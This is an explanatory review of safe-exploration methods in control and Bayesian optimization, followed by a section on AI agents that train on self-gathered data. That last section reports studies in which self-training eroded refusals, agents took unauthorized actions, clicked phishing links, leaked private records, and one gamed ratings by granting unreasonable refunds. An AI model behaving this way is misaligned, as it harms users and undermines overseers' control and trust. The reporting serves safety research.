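A one-dimensional case shows why data enlarge the region. Suppose the model predicts that each step halves the machine's distance x from the target, with a possible error of 0.4x² either way, which grows with distance. Let V(x) = x². V is certain to fall if 0.5x + 0.4x² < x, which holds for every distance below 1.25. If further data reduce the possible error to 0.2x², the learner can guarantee that V falls for every distance below 2.5, even though the machine's behavior has not changed.

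The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. It adjusts the policy to improve performance under the current model.
2. It finds the largest c for which the new policy passes the decrease test.
3. Within that region, it picks the state and action whose outcome is most uncertain, provided that even the worst plausible outcome stays inside.
4. It drives the machine there, records what happens and updates the GP.

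After an exploratory action, the current policy is the backup that brings the machine back. A new policy has a new region of attraction, so the algorithm computes that region before using the policy to collect any data. If the region has shrunk, the algorithm can go back to the old policy.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that the estimated region always lies inside the true one, that no measurement takes the machine out of it, and that the region grows as far as the chosen Lyapunov function allows. This exploration guarantee holds only for an idealized algorithm that must solve an intractable optimization problem. The practical version guarantees only safety.

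The experiment tested the method on a simulated pendulum that a motor had to balance upright. The motor was too weak to stop the pendulum from falling once it tilted beyond a certain angle. The prior model assumed too small a mass and no friction, so the policy based on it was safe only in a small region. After 50 data points, a neural-network policy was safe in a much larger region and controlled the pendulum far better. The pendulum never fell during learning. The experiment used a fixed β of 2, whereas the proof uses a β that grows.

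The grid is the main obstacle to larger systems. A pendulum's state consists of an angle and a speed, so 100 points per axis make a grid of 10,000 points. A robot with eleven state variables would need 10²².

### Planning with a way back

Checking a whole grid is wasteful if only the machine's next few moves need to be verified as safe. Model predictive control plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first part and then plans again from the new state. Safe versions require every plan to end in an invariant set, a set of states in which a known controller can keep the machine indefinitely. If the planner later finds no acceptable new plan, the machine can finish the old one, which ends in the invariant set.

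Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, applied this idea to vehicles that explore unknown surroundings. The vehicle's dynamics are known, but the location of the hazards is not. From the GP's bounds on the safety function they define two sets:

pessimistic set = all states x with ℓ(x) ≥ h

optimistic set = all states x with u(x) − ε ≥ h

The pessimistic set contains the states that are safe even if the safety function is as low as the data allow. The vehicle travels only through these states. The optimistic set contains the states that could still be safe with a margin of ε. Both sets are limited to states that the vehicle can reach and return from within a time limit.

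Under the new exploration rule, the vehicle goes to any state in the pessimistic set where the interval from ℓ(x) to u(x) is at least ε wide, takes a measurement, and repeats until no such state is left. SafeOpt's proof requires measuring the most uncertain candidate every time, which could send a vehicle back and forth across the map. The new rule avoids this, and the limit on the number of measurements no longer depends on how many states there are.

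When the search stops, the pessimistic set contains the whole optimistic set, so nothing is left to discover safely. To see why, suppose some optimistic path still led out of the pessimistic set. The path begins in the known safe set, so it must cross the edge of the pessimistic set. At the edge, ℓ(x) = h, and u(x) is at least h + ε because the path is optimistic. The interval there is then at least ε wide, so the vehicle would have measured there before stopping.

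The argument assumes that the vehicle can go right up to the edge and come back. Prajapat and colleagues give a counterexample, a pendulum that can only rotate anticlockwise and has an unknown obstacle on its circle. It must move closer to learn more about the obstacle, but it can't reverse, and once it is close enough to detect the obstacle, it can no longer avoid a collision. The pendulum can stay safe by keeping its distance, but no algorithm could safely explore its whole safe range. The theorem therefore excludes such systems. Cars, wheeled robots and drones generally satisfy the condition.

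### When the dynamics are unknown

The opposite case has known constraints and unknown dynamics. A racing car's software may have an exact map of the track but only a rough model of how the car will respond at speed. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) treats this case without resets, so the machine learns everything in one continuous run.

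Their planner considers every dynamics model that fits within the GP's confidence bounds. A policy is pessimistically safe if, under all of these models and all permitted disturbances, the machine satisfies the constraints and ends in the known safe set. It is optimistically safe if at least one of the models predicts this with some margin. The machine carries out only pessimistically safe policies.

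When the dynamics are unknown, the machine can't steer precisely to a chosen state to collect data there. The solution is to choose a safe policy that would reach an uncertain state under at least one plausible model. If the machine gets close to that state, it takes the intended measurement. Otherwise, the model must have been wrong at some point along the path, and the data recorded at that point correct it.

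Prajapat and colleagues prove that this process ends in finite time and keeps the machine safe throughout. By then, allowing for a little extra time to move around inside the safe set, the pessimistic set covers every policy that is truly safe by some margin and is connected to the starting policies by a continuous series of safe ones. The process cannot reach safe policies that lack this connection, just as SafeOpt cannot cross an unsafe gap. The required margin has a minimum that depends on the noise.

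Long plans are difficult because errors build up. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics under the policy. In the worst case, an error of size e at every step adds up to e(1 + L + L² + …) by the end of the plan, with one term per step. If L = 1.2, the total is about 26e after 10 steps and more than 45,000e after 50. If L = 0.9, it never exceeds 10e. Long plans are therefore practical only if the system tends to damp its own deviations or the model is extremely accurate.

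In simulation, a drone followed a heart-shaped path despite aerodynamic disturbances, and a car followed a racing line. Over ten random seeds, the method's cumulative shortfall against a controller that knew the true dynamics was about a tenth that of either a method that didn't learn or one that explored before pursuing the task. Planning a control sequence for the car took about 32 milliseconds, which is fast enough for real-time use. The software achieves this speed by testing a finite sample of models from the GP and considering only simple policies.

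### Backup controllers, and an attempt to do without one

A shield applies the same idea by checking each action that a learner proposes and substituting a trusted one if necessary. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a simple linear controller as the backup, along with an invariant set in which that controller is known to keep the system. For each proposed action, a GP dynamics model predicts what would happen if the system took the action and then handed control to the backup for a fixed number of steps. The prediction is a series of ellipsoids that contain the state with high probability. The shield allows the action only if all the ellipsoids lie within the safe states and the last one lies within the invariant set.

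The learned policy can be any neural network, since the proof depends only on the backup controller and the GP. The policy also trains on simulated runs inside the GP model, where unsafe actions do no harm.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested ten simulated tasks, with five runs of each. At the end of training, the shielded system had a safety probability of 1.000 on every task, above the theoretical guarantees of 0.90 to 0.99. On one task, which rewarded moving a cart at a set speed while balancing a pole, the shielded system scored only 31, compared with 152 and 171 for two methods that limit constraint violations only on average. Those methods had safety probabilities of 0.98 and 0.81, respectively.

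Those figures describe the end of training. Some violations occurred early on, before the GP's uncertainty estimates were accurate. The proof assumes accurate estimates, so it does not cover this period, when a learner has the least information and most needs protection.

The hardest task was controlling a hopping robot with eleven observed state variables. The shield overrode the learned policy at every step, so the robot's full reward of 1,000 for staying upright came entirely from the backup controller's actions. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that performance depends critically on the quality of the backup controller and the size of its invariant set, and that verifying large enough sets for such machines is still an open problem.

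In *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025) remove the backup controller. Their safety filter uses a control barrier function, which scores how safe each state is and limits how the score may change, so that the system stays safe. If the learned model is too uncertain, there may be no action that satisfies the filter. Most methods would then call the backup, but theirs explores, using the barrier function to choose actions whose results will help restore safety. They prove that the method achieves safety without a prior model or a backup, as long as the true dynamics belong to the GP's function space.

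But someone still has to supply the barrier function. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, who study robots in unfamiliar surroundings, note that constructing a valid one takes detailed knowledge of the system's dynamics and environment. The method therefore probably shifts much of the need for prior knowledge from the backup controller to the barrier function.

### When one action can have several outcomes

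In *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), a rover may skid, so an action has several possible results. SafeMDP's conditions therefore have to be stricter. Before the rover moves, every state it might end up in, intended or not, must be safe and returnable. From a returnable state, some action must have a chance of making progress towards the known safe set and no chance of leading to a state that isn't returnable. With finitely many states, the rover can then keep trying until it gets back.

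In the earlier example, suppose driving from the ledge to the ramp carries a 1% risk of sliding into the pit. The ledge is then no longer returnable, because the rover has no other way to leave it. So even a small risk can rule out a place that would be acceptable if actions always worked as intended.

Shinde and colleagues assume that the probabilities of the outcomes are known. Their version for continuous states drops the return guarantee because tracking the necessary sets would take too much computation. The robot still avoids unsafe states with high probability, but it may get stuck.

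*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) starts without a model of the dynamics and accepts a limited risk. It returns to separate trials, each a whole run under one control rule. For each rule, the learner estimates the probability that the system is in a safe state at any given moment and the probability that the run ends in a state that allows a reset. It tries a new rule only if the lower confidence bounds on both probabilities are high enough. Many robots are easy to reset, at least during training, but operators can often reset a batch chemical reactor only in the early phases, before irreversible reactions occur.

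A 90% chance of being safe at each moment is a weaker guarantee than a 90% chance of staying safe for the entire run, because different runs can fail at different moments. The method also learns little outside the region it certifies. In a two-dimensional simulation with both limits at 90%, its safety predictions for randomly chosen control rules had a mean squared error of 0.70 after 1,000 rounds, compared with 0.002 without limits. The predicted quantity is a probability between 0 and 1, so an error of 0.70 means the model was close to useless for most of the rules. The guarantee does not cover those rules, but the result shows how much the learner may have to leave unlearned to stay safe.

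### What the methods require of the dynamics

These methods learn different things, but they depend on much the same conditions:

1. **A measurable state.** The learner must be able to observe the state after its actions, with at most small errors of a known kind. If something important is missing from the measurements, two situations that look the same may respond differently to the same action.
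2. **Smoothness, with known limits.** Similar actions in similar states must have similar results, and the learner needs a bound on how quickly the results can change, usually an RKHS norm or a Lipschitz constant. A model other than a GP, such as a neural network, will do only if it comes with equally reliable error bounds.
3. **A backup policy.** There must be a known way to bring the system back, and it must work under every plausible model. Capone and colleagues need a control barrier function instead, and Brogat-Motte and colleagues need a control rule that is known to end in a resettable state.
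4. **An initial invariant set.** Learning has to start in a region where the system can remain safely for as long as necessary. For SafeMDP this can be a single state, and for a method with resets it can be a single safe control rule.
5. **Limited randomness.** Disturbances must have a known maximum size or known probabilities, or the learner must be able to repeat the same trial often enough to estimate their effect.
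6. **Dynamics that do not change.** The learner combines old and new observations into one model, so an action must have the same effect, or the same range of effects, at the end of learning as at the beginning.

Full exploration is guaranteed only if the system can also approach the edge of the known region and still turn back, which the anticlockwise pendulum cannot do.

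## Have the safety guarantees held in practice?

SafeOpt and closely related algorithms have rarely caused harm in published experiments. This record supports the theorem less than it seems to, because the people who built these systems nearly always used much narrower confidence intervals than the theorem's.

### Patients, aircraft and factory machines

In the spinal-cord test by Sui and colleagues, the rat records covered 126 distinct settings, each described by four numbers that specified where the current entered and left the implanted array. Over 300 rounds, SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the region it could reach. However, the researchers had fitted the GP's kernel to recorded stimulations, so the model started with a good estimate of how quickly the muscle response varies, which a clinician with a new patient would have to guess.

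*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) describes the 30 safe flights mentioned earlier, made by a four-rotor aircraft. On each flight the aircraft had to move one metre, and software scored the controller over five seconds. The two controller settings had 10,000 possible combinations. An ordinary Bayesian optimizer would have started with the combination the GP was most uncertain about, and that combination makes the aircraft unstable.

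The researchers chose the kernel by judgement. They expected a change of 0.05 to 0.1 in a setting to make a large difference, so they set the length scale to 0.05. They advise anyone in doubt to assume a short length scale and a large variance, which requires extra trials but makes overconfidence less likely. They also set β to 2. Thirty safe flights are encouraging, but they can't establish a very low failure rate. If every flight had an independent 9.5% chance of failing, all 30 would still be safe one time in 20.

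In a more industrial case, Zagorowska, König and colleagues (2023) used their version of SafeOpt to tune four settings of a precision positioning stage, a motor-driven platform that has to stop within micrometres of its target (*Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation*). To count as safe, the stage had to keep its position error and the high-frequency part of its speed error below fixed limits. The final average position error was 56% below that of the manufacturer's automatic tuner, but tuning took 37 minutes instead of two. They set β to 3 because, they argued, 2 or more is often enough in practice. The paper compares errors and running times but doesn't report how often the limits were broken, so it provides almost no evidence about safety.

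*Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control* (Garg, Silvas and Willems, 2025) presents a method for the thermal system of a battery-electric vehicle, from a project involving the truck maker DAF. A GP chooses the direction of each change in the settings, but a separate rule limits the size of the change, making steps smaller as a measured quantity approaches its known limit. In simulation, the method respected the safety limit and needed 28% less experiment time than random exploration. On a vehicle test bench, it came within 2% of the best possible efficiency. The method is related to SafeOpt but is not an application of it. A poor GP would waste time, but the limit on step size does not depend on the GP. The method works because engineers know the safety limit in advance and can watch the system approach it, whereas in the clinic nobody learns how close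 a stimulation pattern is to the threshold until the patient has felt it.

### Intervals too wide to use

The safety proof in the original SafeOpt paper uses this width multiplier:

β² = 2B + 300γ ln³(t/δ)

Here B is an upper bound on the squared RKHS norm, while γ (the information gain) and δ (the failure probability) are as before. With B = 1, γ = 5, t = 10 and δ = 0.05, t/δ is 200. The logarithm of 200 is about 5.3 and its cube is about 149, so β² is about 223,000 and the interval extends β, or about 472, standard deviations on each side of the prediction.

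In the earlier example with one measurement at x = 0, the standard deviation at that point was 0.10. With β = 472, the interval there would run from about −46 to 48, although the learner has just measured the value as 1 with an error of about 0.1. The learner would have to repeat the measurement more than 2,000 times to bring the lower bound above zero, even if β did not grow.

Fiedler and colleagues list implementations that set β to 2, 3 or 4, and they knew of none that used a valid formula for β.

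Mathematicians have since found far better bounds. The formula for βₜ given earlier, with B now limiting the norm itself, has neither the factor of 300 nor the cubed logarithm. It still contains γ, which is a worst case over all the measurements the learner might have made and is awkward to compute. A newer version uses the measurements that it did make:

β = B + (R/√n) · √(ln det(I + K/n) + 2 ln(1/δ))

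As before, R is the scale of the noise, n is the noise variance in the GP, and K is the table of kernel values between the tried settings. If the measurements carry as much information as in the first calculation and R = √n, β is about 5 instead of 472. Fiedler and colleagues trace the result to a 2012 doctoral thesis and note that machine-learning researchers have rarely used it.

Using a valid interval then shrinks the certified region by a tolerable amount, at least for a simple function. After the single measurement at x = 0, with B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives β ≈ 4.3. With this β, the GP's own lower bound certifies settings up to 0.21 from the measurement, compared with 0.46 for β = 2.

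### What happened with β = 2

Fiedler and colleagues tested the usual shortcut of setting β = 2 under favourable conditions. They generated 100 random functions, each with an RKHS norm of 10, and gave the GP the same kernel they had used to build them. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements and checked whether the whole function lay inside the interval. On average, 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets failed the check. The standard deviation was 3,882, larger than the average, so the interval must have held almost always for many functions and failed most of the time for others.

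Failures counted wherever they occurred, including in places a safe learner would never visit, so the researchers also ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. They supplied a valid Lipschitz constant and compared β = 2 with the valid formula for several values of B. The last row of the table shows results for LoSBO, their own alternative. Final performance is how far the chosen setting lies above the safety threshold, as a percentage of the best possible margin.

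| Version | Runs with an unsafe trial | Same, for the worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (the true norm) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.90% |

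The worst result, 2,862 unsafe runs out of 10,000, came from just one of the hundred functions. The average of about 4% describes the shortcut more fairly, but it offers little reassurance to a user, who has one function and doesn't know whether it is one of the bad ones.

With the true norm, the guarantee held. The theorem permitted unsafe trials in up to 1% of runs, and none of the million runs had any, though almost a third of them never got started. When the researchers set B to a quarter of the true norm, 1,338 of 10,000 runs on the worst function were unsafe, where the theorem would have permitted 100. The valid formula doesn't protect against a wrong kernel either. It also led to unsafe trials in a separate test with a length scale four times too long.

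The good record on real machines is probably due in part to cautious kernel settings, which provided some of the safety margin that β was supposed to provide. The machines may also have responded more smoothly than the test functions. Where a crash does little harm, engineers can adjust β until the crashes stop. Fiedler and colleagues object that this is no longer the problem SafeOpt was meant to solve, since adjusting β involves unsafe trials.

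### Why nobody can look up the norm

A valid β requires an upper limit on the RKHS norm. An engineer may know how large a machine's response can get or how quickly it can change, but neither gives such a limit. For many kernels, the norm adds up the waves that make up the function and gives short waves more weight than long ones. With the squared-exponential kernel, a ripple whose wavelength equals the length scale counts about 19,000 times as much as a very long wave of the same height. So a ripple a thousandth as high as the main curve can contribute 19 times as much to the norm, but ordinary measurement noise would hide it.

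Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical expressions for the norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a numerical upper limit. Some of the expressions use the function's values at a finite number of points, but they require exact values and in general yield only lower limits. Data can never prove an upper limit because the function might have a narrow dip between any two measurements, and the narrower the dip, the larger the norm.

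The norm also depends on regions that the learner should never enter. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a machine whose distance from its target is multiplied by a factor *a* at every step. After 100,000 steps, the distance has shrunk to about 1/22,000 of its starting value if *a* = 0.9999, but has grown about 22,000-fold if *a* = 1.0001. Performance collapses just beyond *a* = 1, which makes the norm enormous even if the function is smooth throughout the safe region.

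A very large B makes settings harder to certify because it is added directly to β. In the one-measurement example, B = 10 gives β ≈ 13.3 and a lower bound of −0.33 at x = 0, so the GP cannot certify even the setting where the learner has just measured a value of 1. Repeating the trial helps, but the uncertainty at a setting falls only with the square root of the number of repeats, so doubling β means roughly four times as many trials. If each trial is a flight or a treatment session, the budget will probably run out before the setting can be certified. It is also unclear how large B should be, since B = 20 was very cautious for the test functions but would be far too small for a function with a norm of 100.

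Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice as long as safety depends on a numerical limit on the norm.

### LoSBO: safety from slope and noise

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, removes the GP from the safety decision. If the learner measures y at a safe setting x, it certifies every setting x′ for which

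y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

Here E is the largest possible measurement error. The proof is the same as SafeOpt's, except that y − E replaces the GP's lower bound. If E and L are correct, the guarantee is certain rather than probable. For example, with E = 0.2, L = 1 and h = 0, a measurement of 1 shows that every point within 0.8 of the measured point is safe.

The GP still chooses which certified setting to try next. An overconfident β can now lead to a poor search but not to an unsafe trial, so the user can tune it freely. In the tests, LoSBO with β = 2 never ran an unsafe trial and found better settings than SafeOpt did with the true norm.

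The test conditions favored LoSBO, though. The noise was bounded, and the algorithm was given the bound. The researchers calculated L from the test function and added 10%. They also started each run in the same connected safe region as the best setting. A real user can't count on any of these conditions. Normally distributed noise, for example, has no maximum size.

Tokmak and colleagues object that the limits on slope and noise are usually unknown too, and that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating the norm. They are right about estimation. Measuring the slope requires trials that must themselves be safe, and a wrong L invalidates LoSBO's proof just as a wrong B invalidates SafeOpt's. But a slope limit is easy to interpret, and Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving it from physics or a detailed simulation. That makes LoSBO the better choice for a machine that engineers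 understand well, but much less useful to a clinician who doesn't know how sensitive a patient is to current.

SafeOpt's proof that the learner eventually explores everything within reach does not carry over to LoSBO. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO would explore badly on some unusual functions, although they met none in their tests. Near the threshold, noise can also push the measurement of a safe setting below h and trigger a needless emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues doubled E in their experiments to avoid these false alarms, but this made the safe region smaller.

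### PACSBO: estimating the norm from data

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) keeps the norm but estimates it during the search. A small neural network makes a first guess from how densely the learner has sampled and from the norm of the GP's mean, which tends to be too low. The algorithm then generates many random functions that agree with the measurements to within the noise and calculates their norms exactly. If the guess is below the average of these norms plus a margin for sampling error, the algorithm raises it by a safety factor.

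The estimate gets tighter with more data. In an example with a true norm of 1, the required value was 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. In another example, with a true norm of 2, SafeOpt ran an unsafe trial when its limit was fixed at 0.4. PACSBO started with similarly optimistic assumptions but corrected them and stayed safe. It also tuned a real pendulum's controller in 15 samples without a failure.

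The guarantee assumes that the average norm of the random functions is at least as large as the real function's norm. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail, especially if the real function is very complex, there are few measurements and the random functions are too simple. The 2024 paper proves only that the norm estimate is probably high enough, not that the search is safe.

The 2025 version adds that proof. It generates 1,000 random functions, ranks them by norm, and uses a value near the top of the ranking, instead of the average, as its estimate. With the parameters used in the experiments, the estimate is high enough with a probability of at least 90%, and the confidence intervals then hold with a probability of at least 99%. Together, these bounds guarantee a safe run with a probability of only about 89%, and that guarantee itself has 99% confidence. An unsafe trial could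 therefore occur in up to about one treatment course in nine, which few clinics would accept.

In practice the estimates did better than that. The algorithm underestimated the norms of two out of 200 test functions, which had norms between 1 and 10. But the researchers built the test functions in much the same way as the algorithm's random functions, so the test couldn't show how the algorithm would do on other kinds of function. The proof requires the norm of the real function to come from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random ones. Tokmak and colleagues concede that this "implies a sampling oracle", meaning a source of functions with the same distribution as real ones.

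The algorithm also stayed safe and improved performance on all six simulated control tasks. Each task began with a policy trained under ordinary conditions. The researchers then changed the conditions, for example by adding wind to a Moon landing, and the algorithm had to correct the policy without a failure. On the same tasks, SafeOpt with a low norm often failed, and SafeOpt with a high norm mostly explored too little or stopped early. The algorithm also made 30 safe trials on a real pendulum.

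An estimate that responds to data seems clearly better than a fixed guess. But it takes a surprising measurement to correct an estimate that is too low, and the first one may be the unsafe trial itself.

### Many settings and many measurements

SafeOpt checks every candidate on a grid, and each additional setting multiplies the size of the grid, as with the Lyapunov method. Fiedler and colleagues consider the grid impractical for more than about three settings.

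Zagorowska and colleagues ran into this problem when tuning the four settings of their positioning stage. The grid version took about 10 seconds to choose the next trial at the start and 20 minutes after 50 trials, when they stopped it. It spent most of the time finding expanders. After more than four hours, its best controller had 2.6 times the error of the automatic tuner's controller. The version that performed well replaces the grid with a numerical search over the continuous range, and it completed 100 trials in 37 minutes.

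The numerical search applies the same safety test but may overlook good expanders. In a simulation with three settings, the algorithm had certified between 0.3% and 31% of the range by the end, depending on how many sample points the search for expanders started from. The proof of full exploration requires the learner to find the most uncertain candidate every time, which a local search cannot guarantee.

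Other researchers divide the search space into smaller regions. LoSBO's safe set is a collection of balls around past trials, so a variant called LoS-GP-UCB searches each ball separately and needs no grid. It picks the setting with the highest upper bound. In the 2015 experiments, this rule sometimes led to too few trials near the edge of the region. Tokmak and colleagues draw small cubes around past trials and give each cube its own fine grid and norm estimate, which keeps distant unsafe regions from inflating the norm. In simulated robots with six and eight settings, their method improved performance, while SafeOpt hardly moved from its starting point.

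Faster calculation does not increase the small share of a high-dimensional space that each certificate covers. A certificate that reaches 0.4 in every direction covers half of a unit square, but only about 0.3% of an eight-dimensional unit cube. The learner therefore needs many more trials to cover the same share of the cube, all of which must be safe.

Large datasets cause a separate problem. The computation an exact GP needs grows with the cube of the number of data points, so ten times as much data takes a thousand times as much computation. Engineers have long used approximations that need less, but these lacked confidence bounds that hold everywhere at once. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (Jagdt, Menn and colleagues, 2026) supplies such bounds for one approximation, which replaces the kernel with a fixed, finite set of sine and cosine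 waves. The error is then at most βσ(x) plus an allowance for the waves left out, and β also includes a term for this omission. In a control test, the method explored about as well as an exact GP and needed less computation on large datasets.

This helps a learner with many records and few settings. The number of waves needed rises steeply with the number of dimensions, and the theorem still assumes a known upper limit on the norm.

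## What happens to AI systems that train on data they gather themselves?

A limit on drift is useful only if AI systems drift without one. Drift can occur in a system's actions, in the data it collects or in the trained model, and any one of these can happen without the others. While it works, a coding agent may start running commands it used to avoid, for example. The tasks and records it collects may move away from the ones people have checked. After training, the model may answer the same test questions differently.

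### A model that writes its own exercises

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained language models without any tasks written by people. Each model writes its own exercises and solves them. Each exercise uses a short Python program, an input and the resulting output. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples.

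One round of training works like this:

1. The model sees a few of its earlier exercises and writes new ones, with an instruction to make them different.
2. Software runs each program. It rejects programs that crash, give different results on two runs, or use packages that could damage the system they run on.
3. Every exercise that passes goes into a permanent collection, from which later rounds take their examples.
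4. The model attempts the exercises, and software checks its answers.
5. A training algorithm adjusts the model using two rewards, one for solving exercises and one for writing useful ones.

The reward for writing an exercise depends on p, the share of the model's own attempts that solve it:

reward = 1 − p if p is between 0 and 1, and 0 if p is exactly 0 or 1

An exercise scores 0.875 if the model solves it in one of eight attempts and 0.125 if the model solves it in seven. As the model improves, the same exercise scores lower, so the model has to write harder ones, and the collected data change by design.

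The collection of exercises looks a little like a growing safe set. It can start from a single program that returns its input unchanged, and each new exercise has to pass a test before joining it. But the test only protects the computer that runs the code, and does not assess how the model will behave after training on the exercise.

Training with this method raised the average score of a coding model with 7 billion parameters from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics tests and from 56.6 to 61.6 on programming tests. Its overall average was higher than those of similar models trained on thousands of examples chosen by people. A different model trained the same way wrote, while reasoning about an exercise, that the aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment" and concluded that such systems still need oversight.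 But a few strange passages are weak evidence of drift without a comparison of the model's safety before and after training.

### Safety scores before and after self-training

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They gave the same harmful requests to four published Absolute Zero models and to the models they were trained from. The requests came from HarmBench (400 requests), HEx-PHI (300), SALAD-Bench (about 21,000) and RedCode-Gen (160 requests for malicious software, given only to the coding models). The table shows the percentage of safe answers, or of refusals for RedCode-Gen, before and after self-training.

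| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7 billion parameters | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | not tested |
| General, 14 billion | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | not tested |
| Coding, 7 billion | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coding, 14 billion | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

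All 14 scores fell. Some of the drops are small enough to be chance, such as the smaller general model's 4.5-point drop on HarmBench, which amounts to 18 answers. Its 6.2-point drop on SALAD-Bench amounts to about 1,300 answers and is much harder to attribute to chance. The smaller coding model refused 50 of the 160 requests for malicious software before self-training and one afterwards.

To see how the decline developed, Shao and colleagues repeated the training of the two smaller models for 200 steps and ran HarmBench every 10 steps. The scores fluctuated but trended downward, which suggests that the losses accumulate. The models' exercises contained nothing openly harmful, so a filter for harmful data would probably not have removed them. Brief safety training afterwards raised the smaller general model's score from 59.5% to 62.75%, slightly below its original 64%.

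One weakness of this evidence is that the starting models had not yet been trained as assistants, which normally includes learning to refuse harmful requests. About a third of their HarmBench answers were unsafe at the start. A company would be more likely to deploy a model that had this training, and its safety might decline less.

In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) started with three small assistant models that refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests. After 500 steps of self-training, the models refused only about 70% to 75%. Most of the loss came in the first 200 steps, and it was similar for Absolute Zero and a second self-training method. Liu and colleagues largely prevented this loss by penalizing changes in a small group of internal features linked to refusal.

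Both studies measured drift in the trained model, but neither trained matching models for the same number of steps on exercises written by people. They therefore can't separate the effect of self-written exercises from that of reinforcement learning in general.

Self-training can change what a computer-operating agent does as well as what it writes. Shao and colleagues also tested SEAgent, which practises computer tasks that get harder as it improves. Across 140 risky situations, the rate at which it completed unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3% after self-training. It often clicked on phishing websites, which it had avoided before training.

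These tests took place after training, but actions can also go wrong during training. Researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba reported that their ROME agent took unauthorized actions during reinforcement learning.

### Agents that change while the model stays the same

Many agents learn without any change to the model's parameters. After each task, the agent writes and stores a short record of what worked. When a new task arrives, software finds the most relevant records and adds them to the model's input. The model then works from different information than before, so its actions can drift.

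Shao and colleagues tested a large coding model that initially refused 99.4% of requests for malicious software. The model worked on a set of ordinary software repairs for three rounds and stored the strategies it learned. When given those strategies, the same model refused only 54.4% of the requests. Telling the model to treat the strategies as references and make its own decision raised refusals to 66.9%.

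Experience gathered from harmless tasks can make an agent more likely to carry out harmful ones, and the effect seems to come from the content of the stored records rather than their length. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents built on seven different models collect experience from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful ones. To test whether any long text placed before a request would distract a model from its safety training, they also replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful web-browsing tasks without stored experience, 51% with it, and 38% with the extra instructions. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the figures were 17%, 22% and 17%.

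The researchers think this happens because records of successful tasks describe how to get things done and contain almost nothing about when to stop. For example, a record of how to light a stove is harmless until someone asks the agent to start a fire. Adding more such records to each prompt made the agents less safe. In a household simulation, the rate of unsafe behaviour rose early and never returned to its starting level. When agents could also store examples of their own refusals, they became safer but began to refuse harmless requests too.

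Drift of this kind can be sudden. Shao and colleagues followed an agent through 100 rounds of a simulated customer-service job, and it behaved steadily until about round 60. It had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. From then on, it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings, and its safety score collapsed. Each test used only ten questions, so the exact size of the collapse means little, but a monitor designed to detect slow decline could easily have failed to give advance warning.

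Agents can also store tools, which are pieces of code they write for one task and reuse in another. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records. It later used the same tool on medical records, leaving in the ages and postcodes that could identify patients. In 25 two-part tests of this kind, agents behaved unsafely about 65% of the time on average. The tests did not include agents without stored tools for comparison, so they show that agents write and use tools carelessly, but not that agents become more careless over time.

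### SEABench and its two failure rates

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison. An agent works as a personal assistant for a fictional user, with access to 89 files, including emails, appointments, bank records and health records. It first does several ordinary tasks and may update its standing instructions, its memory procedures or its tools. The researchers then switch off updates and give it tasks that it can complete safely but might not. A second agent, identical except that it never updates itself, does the same tasks.

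The benchmark has 48 sequences of ten tasks each. Half of the tasks give the agent a chance to learn, and the other half test its safety. Nobody attacks the agent or asks it to break a rule. In a typical failure, the agent receives feedback that an answer was incomplete, adopts a rule to include every relevant detail, and then discloses private information to someone who doesn't need it.

With three recent models, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna, the agents that updated themselves failed 316 of 720 safety tests (44%), while the agents that never updated failed none. The updates also raised the share of test tasks the agents completed from 36% to 47%.

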